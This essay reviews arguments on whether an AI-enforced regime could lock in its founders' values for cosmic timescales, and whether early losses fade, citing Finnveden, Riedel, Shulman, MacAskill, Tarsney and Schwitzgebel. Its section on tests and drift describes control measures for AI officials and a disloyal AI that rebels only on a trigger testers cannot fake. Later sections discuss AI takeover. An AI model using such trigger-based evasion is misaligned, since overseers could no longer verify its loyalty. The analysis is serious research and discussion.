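Error correction protects stored data, but an AI official has to learn, and learning could change its goals. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers who understood how an AI's goals form might be able to exclude most of these influences, but not learning itself. New facts wouldn't affect goals kept in a separate file, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of AGI.

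A related problem is that the system's concepts could change. The constitution reserves office for the founders and the people they name. If the system revises its concept of a person, perhaps after it is presented with an emulation of a founder, its criteria for who can hold office may change too.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several safeguards. The regime could regularly reset officials to a state it has already tested, as long as their work doesn't require long memories. Officials who need long memories could work under supervisors who know less about the task and have had less chance to drift. The supervisors might not be able to judge every decision, but they could block anything catastrophic. For a new or important question, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it the relevant facts, and let it decide. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts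 of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

Whoever briefs the copied minds would have great influence over their answer. A fresh copy started in the year 500,000 would need to learn about half a million years of history before it could understand most questions. The proposed solution is to start several copies, brief them in different ways, let some advise on how to brief the others, and then have them all discuss the question.

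The regime could also take a majority vote among many officials with slightly different experiences. If each of 101 officials has a 10% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that most of them do is less than one in 10²³. But this works only if the officials drift independently. If there is a 10% chance that somebody finds an argument that persuades them all of the wrong answer, the chance of a wrong vote is still 10%, however many officials there are.

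The regime would therefore have to look for systematic change as well. It could check whether well-informed copies endorse things that less-informed copies strongly reject, or whether copies with different experiences can't settle their disagreements. Engineers could then often find the cause and change the design. If they couldn't, a cautious regime might keep its AI away from the arguments that cause the change, even if that meant banning some kinds of philosophy or stopping technological progress altogether. Stopping progress too early could be fatal, because a civilisation that can't leave Earth will eventually die there. And if enough reflection leads everyone to similar values, only regimes that restrict philosophy could keep different ones.

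Tests also have a weakness, because some situations are impossible to fake, even if testers as capable as the system they are testing should be able to spot any clue that would give the test away. For example, a disloyal official could decide to rebel only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number, which the testers can't calculate. The regime could supervise officials more closely whenever they meet something that no test has covered, or inspect their internal workings directly if researchers learn to read them well enough. The authors think it more likely than not that a regime prepared to pay for it could eventually build highly readable AGI. They also think it more likely than not that a regime could remove practically all the internal drift it wanted to. How well present systems keep their values is a separate, empirical question.

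### Surviving disasters and rebels

Natural disasters could still end the regime. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so the argument depends on an AI civilisation being much harder to destroy than we are.

There are good reasons to think a regime run by AI would survive natural threats. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then animals. AI systems that run on nuclear power or large energy stores could keep operating. Biological diseases wouldn't infect them, and error correction would stop the random copying errors that let biological viruses evolve. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, but Finnveden,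 Riedel and Shulman point out that the regime could move to a few nearby star systems and stay in contact. More distant colonies could take copies of the same values and an agreed procedure for settling any differences if they met again.

The argument about rebels assumes a dominant institution that wants to stay in control, has unchallenged military and economic power, and can make as many stably aligned AI systems as it needs. If AI systems do all the essential work, the population can't bring down the government by going on strike, and if the army has no human soldiers, there is no one to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Anyone who wanted to overthrow the regime would have to actively harm it, and the regime could watch for that.

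At the extreme, a government could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight graphics chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they could probably perform at least roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. That comes to $87,600 per person per year, far more than any government could afford. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After twenty years, the yearly cost would be about $2,400 per person at the slower rate and about $1 at the faster rate. Current hardware is approaching physical limits, which may slow the decline, but AGI would probably also make societies much richer.

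The regime would probably only need to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from settling parts of space that it didn't control. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, but only if they could unsettle its AI officials. The authors are mainly uncertain about cybersecurity, since some attacks might do worldwide damage only in a very centralised world. A regime run by many copies of the same AI might be especially exposed, because one flaw could affect them all.

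A regime that nobody can overthrow by rebellion could still let its citizens vote to replace it, if its goals allow that. The founders' constitution does not allow this, at least for the founders' own offices.

The argument covers every kind of opponent except alien civilisations, because they might be as strong as the regime when it first met them. But such a meeting is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut each small cluster of galaxies off from the rest, and a regime that controlled a whole cluster by then would never face outsiders again.

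### How confident the three authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain about aligning AI and keeping it aligned. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They are more confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because even a completely stagnant regime could last that long. They put the probability that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible at 20% or more, and they think it more likely than not if aliens are left aside.

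These are probabilities that somebody with enough power and determination could build such a society, not that anybody will. If there is a 50% chance that it is feasible, and a 10% chance that someone would build it if it were, then the chance that it happens is 5%. The 10% is invented, and the paper doesn't estimate it. The authors acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to set up an institution whose goals they could never change.

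They also think stability might need very little deliberate effort. Values could settle by default if technology matured, people stopped dying, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage. They describe this combination as "not very unlikely". The founders' rules might then last without elaborate safeguards, because nothing would push society to change them.

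### Rulers, successors and treaties

MacAskill accepts the feasibility argument and also claims that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects. He answers the objection that history has been in constant flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict where the ball will go while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in a slot. He is more concerned with whether values survive than with whether any particular person or government does, and he describes several further technologies that could preserve values.

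One is the end of ageing. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. The example is perhaps weaker than it sounds, because what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say about copies of selfish people suggests that the copies of Stalin might well purge one another. Copies that cared only about the regime would be safer, but they would not be exact copies of Stalin.

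Values could survive the death of every ruler if the rulers' successors were designed to hold them. Most minds that people create after AGI will probably be AI systems, and their makers will be able to choose what they care about. Parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship are more likely to sincerely support it than to secretly hate it, because it will have designed them to support it, so it would not need to watch them.

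The same thing could happen without a dictator. Science is often said to advance as older researchers die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and morality may advance in a similar way. If each generation chooses the moral views of the next, this source of progress could disappear. One period's prevailing views could then last simply because people wanted their successors to be good by the standards of the day.

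People might also change themselves. Someone who could edit their own beliefs might make their religious faith immune to evidence, or make their loyalty to a party permanent to prove it. Others might do so under social pressure, for example to show that they could never be tempted by views their community finds abhorrent. Some of these changes would remove any reason to reverse them, as when a person chooses both to obey a certain teacher and to want to go on obeying. The immortal twelfth founder, who could repeal the constitution with a sentence but has no wish to, could use the same technology to keep herself from ever wanting to.

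Losses could also last even if nobody rules alone. MacAskill suggests that two countries could design AI systems to enforce a treaty between them and give those systems authority over both countries' armies and police forces. Each side would need to understand the other's AI systems in enough detail to check that they were loyal to the treaty. Both might accept this arrangement to avoid the costs of war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that groups with different values could build AI systems that represent a compromise and have the power to enforce it. That would solve the problem that each side expects the other to break its promises later. But it would be just as effective at preserving a bad bargain, such as a division of outer space that leaves most people with nothing.

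### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler who wants permanent power doesn't need all of this technology at the start, because ten secure years may be enough to secure another twenty. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity", after "longevity escape velocity" in ageing research, which means that life expectancy rises faster than people grow older. The scope of what is locked in can also grow. A group might at first secure only its own position and later entrench particular laws, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to more.

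The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, and he even considers it possible that the American founders did. If the United States wins the race to build AI far more capable than people, and then sets up AI-enforced institutions based on its constitution, some of the values of 1787 could last an extremely long time.

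Whether this process makes a hold on power permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If h(t) is the chance per year of losing power after t years in office, the chance of still being in power after T years is e^(−H), where H is the integral of h(t) from 0 to T. The chance of never losing power is above zero only if H stays below some finite limit as T grows, which roughly means that h(t) must fall faster than 1/t.

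Doubling the length of each secure period isn't enough for true permanence; each period must also be safer than the last. If the risk stays at 10% per doubling period, the yearly risk falls only about as fast as 1/t. The leaders' chance of lasting then drops from 6% for a billion years to about 2% for a trillion, and it continues towards zero. They might make each period safer if every period gave them better AI and better defences, but this is less automatic than the image of an escape velocity implies.

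The process could also serve good ends. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a society could use a short period of reflection to secure a longer one, and continue in this way towards a good outcome.

### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates, without using a model, that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. His reasons are that AGI this century is very likely, that it could bring rapid technological change, and that people in power will probably try to keep that power once they have the means.

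As a simple example, suppose the future will turn out either worthless (0) or excellent (1), with each equally likely today. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a fall of a third would leave about 0.167 on average. This could happen if there were a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100 and the odds otherwise stayed even. It could also happen if nothing is ever completely settled, but events this century are certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other.

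The second possibility doesn't require a permanent regime. A civilisation on a bad path in 2100 would still have about a one-in-five chance of reaching the excellent future. MacAskill's estimate is therefore compatible with a good deal of later correction, and one could accept it while doubting that the founders' constitution will last a billion years.

### Doubts about the argument

Karnofsky described his earlier treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He believes most of his argument for the century's importance would survive without lock-in, because this century would still be the last chance to influence the change from a world run by people to one run by something very different. That seems right, but it doesn't support the case for permanence, because without lock-in a badly managed transition would be an early loss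 that later generations might well undo.

His most vivid example of stability is an imagined society of digital people whose virtual environment resets itself whenever some important feature changes. Whoever controlled the computer would have nearly complete control of that society. The example applies less well to the founders' subjects, who are, at least at first, biological people living in the physical world under a constitution that leaves private life alone.

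The dependence on alignment is a bigger concern. AI could escape human control in some possible futures and obey its owners forever in others, so it is consistent to worry about both. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if nobody solves alignment in time, misaligned AI systems will most likely rule the world. Ordinary politics, with its ups and downs, would then continue only if people agreed not to build such systems. So failing to solve alignment would defeat the founders' plan without making the future any easier to correct.

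The order of events may also be a problem. Alignment is easier for an institution that is already dominant, since it can ban its rivals and take its time. But the founders become dominant by winning a race, with systems they may not have had time to understand. Those systems would probably help design and test the next generation, and if their goals differed subtly from the founders', they could pass those goals on. The paper's safeguards depend on at least one version of the AI being known to be loyal, so that the regime can use it to restore or check the others.

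This allows an outcome between control and takeover. The founders' AI might be loyal enough to win power and hold it for centuries, but its values might slowly drift afterwards. The constitution would then end without reformers repealing it. Whether that would count as a correction depends on what the AI officials valued by then, and there seems to be no general reason to expect those values to be better than the founders'.

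### Who would want it to last?

Some people with this power might use it to make their arrangements permanent, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give several reasons why. Almost any preference about the future, a libertarian's as much as a dictator's, is a reason to stop the future from straying too far from it. Great wealth would make stability easier to afford. A group may also act first out of fear that its opponents will entrench themselves. MacAskill writes that leaving one's values unprotected could seem "morally reckless" if a fascist regime might take over later.

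Self-interest alone might lead a ruler to seek very long-lasting stability. AI could make wars and changes of power happen much faster, since it thinks faster than people do. If events ran a thousand times as fast, a ruler who wanted forty safe years would need a government that could survive the equivalent of forty thousand years of ordinary history. Once she had that much stability, getting more might take little extra effort. And if medicine gave her an unlimited lifespan, she would have selfish reasons to care about the next million years.

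However, the three authors think reaching agreement is a much larger obstacle than the cost. Even the dozen founders might not agree among themselves. Some groups may also be so unsure of what they want that they would rather leave the decision to future people, though they might still want to protect the conditions for a good discussion.

A group like that could build an institution that only democratic votes or moral reflection could change. It would need much of what a tyranny needs, including loyal AI, protected copies and a ban on rival armies, but people could still correct mistakes in its laws. The founders could also allow for correction, for example by keeping the monopoly on office but letting their successors abolish it after a long enough debate. The constitution would then be permanent only if those successors never wanted to give up their power.

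## The case that early effects fade or cannot be foreseen

The case for permanence describes what a determined group could do with loyal AI and unchallenged power. Most actions aren't protected from later change in this way. People pass laws, found companies and start religions, and then people with other plans change them. Over a million years, an enormous number of later choices could alter the effects of a choice made today. Some philosophers conclude that hardly anyone now alive can foreseeably make the very distant future better or worse.

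They mainly argue against longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mostly on how our actions might affect the far future. But the same arguments apply to the founders' constitution. If they are right, we should object to it because of its effects over the next few hundred or thousand years and ignore the rest of the billion years.

### Three things "washing out" can mean

People use "washing out" for three different claims. The first is that an early effect shrinks to almost nothing. By the year 5,000, for example, reformers might have long since repealed the founders' constitution, and life might be much as it would have been without the founders. The second is that the effect lasts, but nobody in the founders' day could have known whether it would be good or bad. The constitution might have led to different borders, religions and people, even if nobody had enforced it for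 millennia. The third is that an action's possible good and bad effects in the distant future are equally likely and equally large, so they cancel in expectation.

An early loss corrects itself if its effects shrink over time, but not if they are merely impossible to foresee. If the constitution makes the year 5,000 worse in ways nobody could have predicted, people living then still bear the loss. The argument from unpredictability is therefore about what we should consider when we decide, and it could be correct even if many early losses last for ever.

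Unpredictability doesn't guarantee that effects cancel, either. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, *Synthese*, 2023) mentions a society whose moral values move one step up or down in each period, with equal probability. Suppose each period is a century and the founders push the values down by one step. After a million years, or 10,000 periods, the values will typically have drifted about 100 steps (the square root of 10,000), so a forecast of where they will be is nearly useless. Yet they will still be, on average, one step lower than they would have been without the founders' push. The founders' effect would fade only if something pulled the society back towards a usual level. If that pull closed 10% of the gap each century, about a third of the founders' step would remain after a thousand years and almost none after ten thousand.

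Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* makes separate arguments about effects that shrink over time and effects that are hard to predict. He calls the shrinking "rapid diminution", as Harris explains in *Summary*, written for the Global Priorities Institute. The further ahead we look, the less likely an action is to have the effect we wanted, but the larger that effect could be, so its expected value depends on which changes faster. Thorstad thinks the probability usually falls faster than the size grows, and he cites studies of bombed cities that found no detectable effect of the bombing half a century later. He uses "washing out" only for actions whose huge effects might as easily be terrible as wonderful.

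Thorstad gives several reasons to distrust long-range forecasts. Nobody has a track record over centuries, and professional forecasters often refuse to look that far ahead. The value of the world is especially hard to predict because it depends on many other things, such as population, health and education. Even evidence that an action will help may mislead us, since we have seen only a small part of what is relevant. He adds that we often fail to think of the options with the best long-term effects.

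Thorstad accepts some exceptions. Astronomers can predict the paths of asteroids far in advance, so searching for one that might hit the Earth is a sound way to protect the distant future. He also says that a philanthropist who is free to fund any cause could do far worse than choose a longtermist one. But he claims that such cases are rare. Founding a world government is also a rare kind of decision, so the founders' constitution might last even if Thorstad is right about nearly everything people do.

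### Tarsney's model: growth against interruption

Tarsney asks when an attempt to improve the far future is worth more, in expectation, than an ordinary good deed. Such an attempt aims to put the world in a better state than it would otherwise be in. It matters in the long run only if the better state lasts and the worse one would have lasted too. For example, preventing a bad constitution makes little difference to the year 5000 if the constitution would have collapsed within a decade anyway.

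The model represents both requirements with what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events. A negative event ends the better state, such as a war that destroys civilisation, while a positive event brings about that state where it was missing, such as another species building a new civilisation. After the first event of either kind, it no longer matters which state the world started in. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

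The founders' constitution can stop making a difference in two ways: it is repealed, or a world that avoided it later gets something similar. The correction model's illustrative rates are 1 in 1,000 per year for repeal and 1 in 9,000 for return, which add up to an r of 1 in 900. At that rate, there is an even chance that within about 620 years the founders' victory will no longer affect whether people live under such rules.

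The model sets these interruptions against growth. Tarsney assumes that civilisation will spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of stars it has settled grows roughly with the cube of time. The expected value of the attempt is then:

expected value = p × ∫ (E + V × N(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the attempt raises the chance of the better state at the start, E is the yearly value of that state on Earth, V is its yearly value per settled star, and N(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The integral starts a thousand years from now and ends when the last stars burn out. In a second version of the model, nobody leaves the solar system, so N(t) is always zero and the integral ends when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

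The chance that an early effect survives falls exponentially, which eventually outweighs the cubic growth in value from space settlement. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴, where r is the rate of nullifying events. Making those events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the expected value by about ten thousand while civilisation is still spreading through the Milky Way, compared with ten if there is no settlement.

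Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is deliberately low, since it assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance would rise by only one percentage point. Tarsney also assumes 6 billion healthy life-years per year on Earth, ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and 300 million people around an average star. The table shows how many times more valuable the work to prevent extinction would be than the health programmes.

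| Rate of nullifying events | With space settlement | Without space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 per year | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million per year | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million per year | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Work to prevent extinction has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 (one event every 7,400 years) with settlement, or about 0.000000012 (one event every 83 million years) without it. The second threshold is the value of r at which the expected value, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹/r life-years, equals 10,000. Tarsney finds it plausible that the true rate is below the first threshold but calls the second extremely demanding. Both thresholds depend on the cautious inputs. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as today, the second would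 rise to 0.006, or one event every 170 years.

Uncertainty also favours the long-term option. If we assign one chance in a thousand to space settlement and, given settlement, one in a thousand to a yearly rate of one in a million or less for events that would cancel the early effect, extinction work is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds for people willing to maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views, nearly all of the advantage comes from possibilities with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people doubt that such tiny chances should guide our choices.

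These thresholds apply to a small grant against extinction. Tarsney expects r to be higher for changes to values and institutions, such as the founders' constitution, because later people can more easily undo them, or achieve them later if we fail now. But the founders also have far more influence than a donor, and once they have won, p is close to 1. The effect of their constitution can be a catastrophe even if it fades very early by cosmic standards. If the constitution removes a tenth of the 6 billion life-years each year and r is 1 in 900, the expected loss is 540 billion life-years, even if nobody ever leaves the solar system. At Tarsney's conversion of 30 life-years per life, that is equivalent to 18 billion deaths.

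Tarsney thinks that ignorance is a bigger obstacle to lasting influence than lack of power. Someone who knew the exact chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Good changes may therefore fail to last because we can't tell which ones would. This might be less of a problem for the founders. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast much further ahead than people can, which would make leaders less likely to lose power through a mistake.

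### Webb's model: forecasts that get noisier

Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, treats the far future as a problem of weighing unreliable evidence. Somebody estimates the benefit of an action in each future year. The estimates are right on average, but the variance of their errors, f(t), grows with time. Before making any estimates, this person expects the action to have no net effect, with a variance of σ² around that expectation. The rules of probability then require them to multiply the estimate for year t by:

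D(t) = 1/(1 + f(t)/σ²)

When the errors are small, D(t) is close to 1 and the person can accept the estimate almost unchanged. As the errors grow, D(t) falls towards zero and the person returns to the initial expectation of no effect. The person in the model cares about everyone equally and discounts only the evidence, even though the result looks like a discount on the welfare of future people.

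In Webb's example, one project is predicted to add 100 healthy life-years per year for 70 years, and another 50 per year from year 200 to year 1,000. At face value, the totals are 7,000 and 40,000. Suppose the error variance grows in proportion to time and reaches σ² after 20 years, so that D(t) = 1/(1 + t/20). The totals become about 3,000 and 1,500, so the short-term project is now about twice as good.

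The expected value of a lasting benefit depends on how fast the errors grow. If their variance grows in proportion to time or more slowly, a benefit that seems likely to continue forever still has infinite expected value. With proportional growth, however, the total builds up extremely slowly. Using the numbers above, a constant yearly benefit is worth about 36 certain years of that benefit if it lasts a century, and only about 355 if it lasts a billion years. If the variance grows with the square of time, the total is finite, and a benefit that lasts forever is worth only about 31 certain years.

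Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimated the model from forecasts that covered up to 20 years. Forecast errors grew fairly gradually and roughly in proportion to time, although the data could not reliably distinguish a straight line from a curve. This is mildly encouraging for long-range planning, but a billion years is fifty million times longer than the longest of these forecasts. Tarsney knows of no comparable set of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead.

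Webb also points out that most research tests forecasts of what will happen, while the model depends on forecasts of what would happen if somebody acted. These may be much harder to make, but they can also be easier. In the society whose values drift at random, for example, nobody can predict the values, but the average effect of the founders' push is known.

Webb acknowledges that his model does not suit actions that push the world into an "attractor state", one that society tends to stay in once it arrives. In such cases the future can become more predictable with time. During the founders' race for power, nobody may know who will govern ten years later, but once loyal AI systems enforce the constitution, the year 10,000 may be fairly easy to predict. Webb recommends Tarsney's approach for these cases. His model therefore gives a reason to ignore the constitution's distant effects only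 if the founders have failed to entrench it.

### Schwitzgebel on the next billion years

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) makes the stronger claim that what we expect to happen more than a billion years from now should not influence our decisions at all. He gives three arguments, one about infinite effects and two about finite ones.

If the universe lasts forever, each of our actions will probably have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and the total has no defined value. Even a 0.1% chance of such a universe leaves an action's expected value undefined. But Schwitzgebel points out that the same problem arises when we compare giving to charity with burning down a neighbour's house. It affects any calculation that adds up effects without a time limit, and it gives no particular reason to think that early losses fade.

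In his cluelessness argument, he assumes a finite future and claims that we cannot justifiably guess which actions would have good effects a billion years from now. He supports this with stories that lead to absurd advice. In one, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years. A year in which the planet has humans and other thriving species is worth X. A year without humans is worth X/100, or X/200 if they damaged the planet by destroying themselves violently. The next billion years are therefore worth about 10 million X if humans die out peacefully now, but only about 5 million X if they continue and then destroy themselves violently. The story implies that people should stop having children, because dolphins and other animals would be better off.

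In another story, someone starts a nuclear war to teach humanity caution. The war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it frightens any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that period rises from 13.3% (0.98¹⁰⁰) to 14.0% (0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰).

Schwitzgebel recommends neither course. He argues that such stories are easy to invent and that we have no good way to choose between them and the longtermists' own, which he calls "a card-tower of hand-waving plausibilities". He accepts that if we could justify even a slight preference, such as 50.1% against 49.9%, the enormous stakes would let longtermists rely on it. His argument therefore depends on the claim that we can't justify even that.

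This seems too strong for the founders' constitution. One could tell a similar story in which it teaches people never again to let one company hold so much power, but that lesson can only help a society that has escaped the constitution. If AI systems go on enforcing it, predicting that the founders' chosen heirs will still hold office in a billion years requires only that one arrangement continue, so we don't have to trace a long chain of causes through a changing world. We would still have to compare that future with the one the founders prevented, which is harder. Schwitzgebel grants that if we could completely destroy the Earth, it would be reasonable to expect the billion-year future to be much worse, so he doesn't think all distant effects are beyond judgement.

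### Checking the compounded odds

According to the negligibility argument, even if we know which actions are likely to help, the chance of their helping in a billion years is too small to matter. Schwitzgebel supposes that an action's intended good effects have a 50% chance of washing out each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance that the effects last that long is one in 2^10,000,000, or about one in 10^3,010,300. This is well below the "one in 10^1,000,000" that he gives as an upper limit.

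He also tries numbers much more favorable to longtermism. He supposes that if humanity survives the next 10,000 years, there is a 1% chance that it nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values. After that, the chance of extinction or washing out is 1% per million years. The chance of surviving a thousand such periods without either is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0043% (he gives 0.004%). With the initial 1% included, the overall chance is about one in 2.3 million.

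The calculation is correct, but it covers only the time after the first billion years. If locked-in good values had a 1% chance of ending every million years, they would last about 100 million years on average. The chance of reaching that state is 1%, so the expected duration is nearly a million years before the billion-year mark and about 43 years after it. Schwitzgebel could therefore be right to ignore everything beyond a billion years, but an early loss with the same chance of ending could still last for a tenth of the first billion years.

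He does not say exactly where we should stop counting. He suggests a point between a thousand and a billion years from now, and mentions ten thousand, a million and ten million as possibilities. The choice among these matters a great deal for the founders' constitution. If the constitution lasts ten million years, it will have governed people for fifty times as long as humanity has existed so far.

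### Whether the risk of reversal ever disappears

Compounding leads to such tiny chances only if the risk of reversal never falls close to zero, and people who believe in lock-in expect it to do so. If the founders' constitution has a 50% chance of falling in its first century and that risk then halves every century, its chance of lasting forever is about 29%. If the risk instead stays at 50%, the chance is Schwitzgebel's one in 10^3,010,300, but nobody could tell the two cases apart during the first century.

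Schwitzgebel had earlier used a similar argument about extinction. The blog post *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), which finds his objections to longtermism unpersuasive, quotes his claim that humanity can't survive existential risks of 1 in 100 per century for a million years. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of survival would be only about 2 in 10⁴⁴, but it could be far higher if only the first few dozen of those ten thousand centuries were dangerous.

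He does consider whether AI could lock in a system of world government, but gives two reasons to doubt it. A rigid system might fail when an unforeseen problem arises. And future generations with the creativity and intelligence that philosophers value probably wouldn't let us bind them to our values forever.

The point about creative successors applies more to good lock-ins than to bad ones. A good society would presumably want citizens who think for themselves, and some of them might later reject its values. The heirs of a bad regime's founders may prefer subjects who don't think for themselves, and could design their successors accordingly. Rigidity would endanger both kinds of society, but a regime that fails because it can't adapt may bring civilisation down with it, leaving nobody to correct anything.

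So this reply shows that compounding alone can't rule out a loss that lasts a billion years, but not that the risk of reversal will ever fall far enough for one. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a regime would need an average risk of no more than about one in 1.4 billion per year. Nothing people have built has lasted long enough to show that such a rate is possible, so the evidence has to come from arguments about error correction and loyal AI.

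But as with an uncertain correction rate, even a small chance that the risk falls to practically zero outweighs the rest of the calculation. We would have to be almost perfectly certain that lock-in can't happen to reach odds near one in 10^3,010,300. Schwitzgebel says he isn't committed to particular numbers, and he gives no argument that a locked-in system must keep a risk as high as 1% per million years.

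### Whether extinction and AI takeover are special cases

Many people who expect most effects to fade make an exception for human extinction. They conclude that we should try to survive and not worry much about how good the distant future will be, since we can't predictably change that. MacAskill's Forethought essay disputes this.

MacAskill points out that the same argument would leave us with no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own, so to call a takeover bad for the far future, we have to judge that their civilisation would be worse than one run by people. He sees no strong reason why we could make that judgement but could not judge whether the distant future would be better with the United States or with China dominating the world.

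This argument works against people who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the far future but think it hopeless to influence the far future in any other way. Schwitzgebel's position survives it because he takes AI risk seriously for its possible effects over the next several hundred years and doesn't need to appeal to the far future.

One possible reply is that human societies resemble each other more than they would resemble a society run by AI, so the damage from an AI takeover is easier to foresee. MacAskill answers that futures under human control could also differ enormously in value. Another possible reply is that AI systems would be much harder to remove from power than a human government. That may well be true, but making this reply means accepting most of the case for permanence, because AI systems that could hold power for ever for themselves could presumably also hold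 it for the founders if they were loyal.

MacAskill also doubts that extinction would leave our part of the universe empty, because another species or, failing that, aliens might replace us. If each has a 50% chance, roughly in line with his estimates, the chance that somebody replaces us is 75%. If the replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter of what it would be worth if nobody could replace us. MacAskill mentions a 75% reduction as an example.

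If the replacements were a third better than us, there would be no expected loss (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). So even the claim that extinction is bad for the far future depends on a comparison between civilisations. Schwitzgebel uses the possibility of a better successor species to argue that we can't make such comparisons and should leave the distant future out of our decisions. MacAskill thinks we can make them and should then also make them for partial losses.

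Both of Tarsney's estimates are rough. He cites work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues in which plausible rates for the appearance of civilisations in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so his figure for aliens could be far too high or far too low. He thinks the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may well exceed 1.2 in 100 million. At that rate, one would be 99.8% likely to evolve within 500 million years.

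Even if MacAskill's estimates are right, the prospect of another species replacing us lowers the stakes of extinction by a factor of about four and does not make the founders' constitution last any longer. That factor is small compared with the differences in how long losses last. If a replacement took 100 million years to appear and reformers took a thousand years to repeal the constitution, the loss from extinction would still last 100,000 times as long.

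## The case that later reflection would undo early losses

Early effects can fade without anyone trying to undo them, but people who trust in reflection also expect that the founders, their heirs or their AI advisers will at some point ask whether the constitution is a good one, decide that it isn't, and repeal it. Even if repeal took ten thousand years, it would prevent nearly all of the loss over a billion-year future.

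In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make much of this case, though they end up doubting it. After the AI transition, each person could run billions of simulations of how they would think after millions of years of reflection. AI systems would probably reason about ethics better than any human can. Bostrom, whom they quote, compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Many moral disputes also rest on disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and good advisers could settle which consequences to expect.

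Recent history also gives some reason for optimism. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have changed greatly over a few hundred years, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. If people's views improved because they became wiser and better educated, advice from superhuman AI should improve them further. In the most optimistic version of this argument, even a global dictator would work out what is good, come to want it and bring most of it about, so it would hardly matter who won the race to build AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed a dictator would act this way.

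Even the main argument for permanence allows for later reflection to undo early losses. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions with serious philosophical ambitions might converge on similar behaviour from very different starting points. This could happen if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, as moral realism holds, or if agents in a very large universe have reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do. The authors hope that few institutions would avoid convergence by refusing to pursue certain philosophical questions.

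### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a secure period in which humanity works out what is good before it makes irreversible choices such as settling other galaxies. It would begin once people had reduced existential risk to a very low level. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes a summary in which Ord suggests it could last centuries or more, other writers suggest tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill suggests perhaps a million. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

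Ord gave more detail in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), a forum post that proposes a variant of the idea. He wants to continue the messy moral progress that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have produced over the last three thousand years, and he is wary of giving it a formal structure. He thinks this process should succeed if people remove the traps where humanity could get stuck and allow enough time, ideally thousands of years. He wants this to happen before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with help from narrower tools such as theorem provers.

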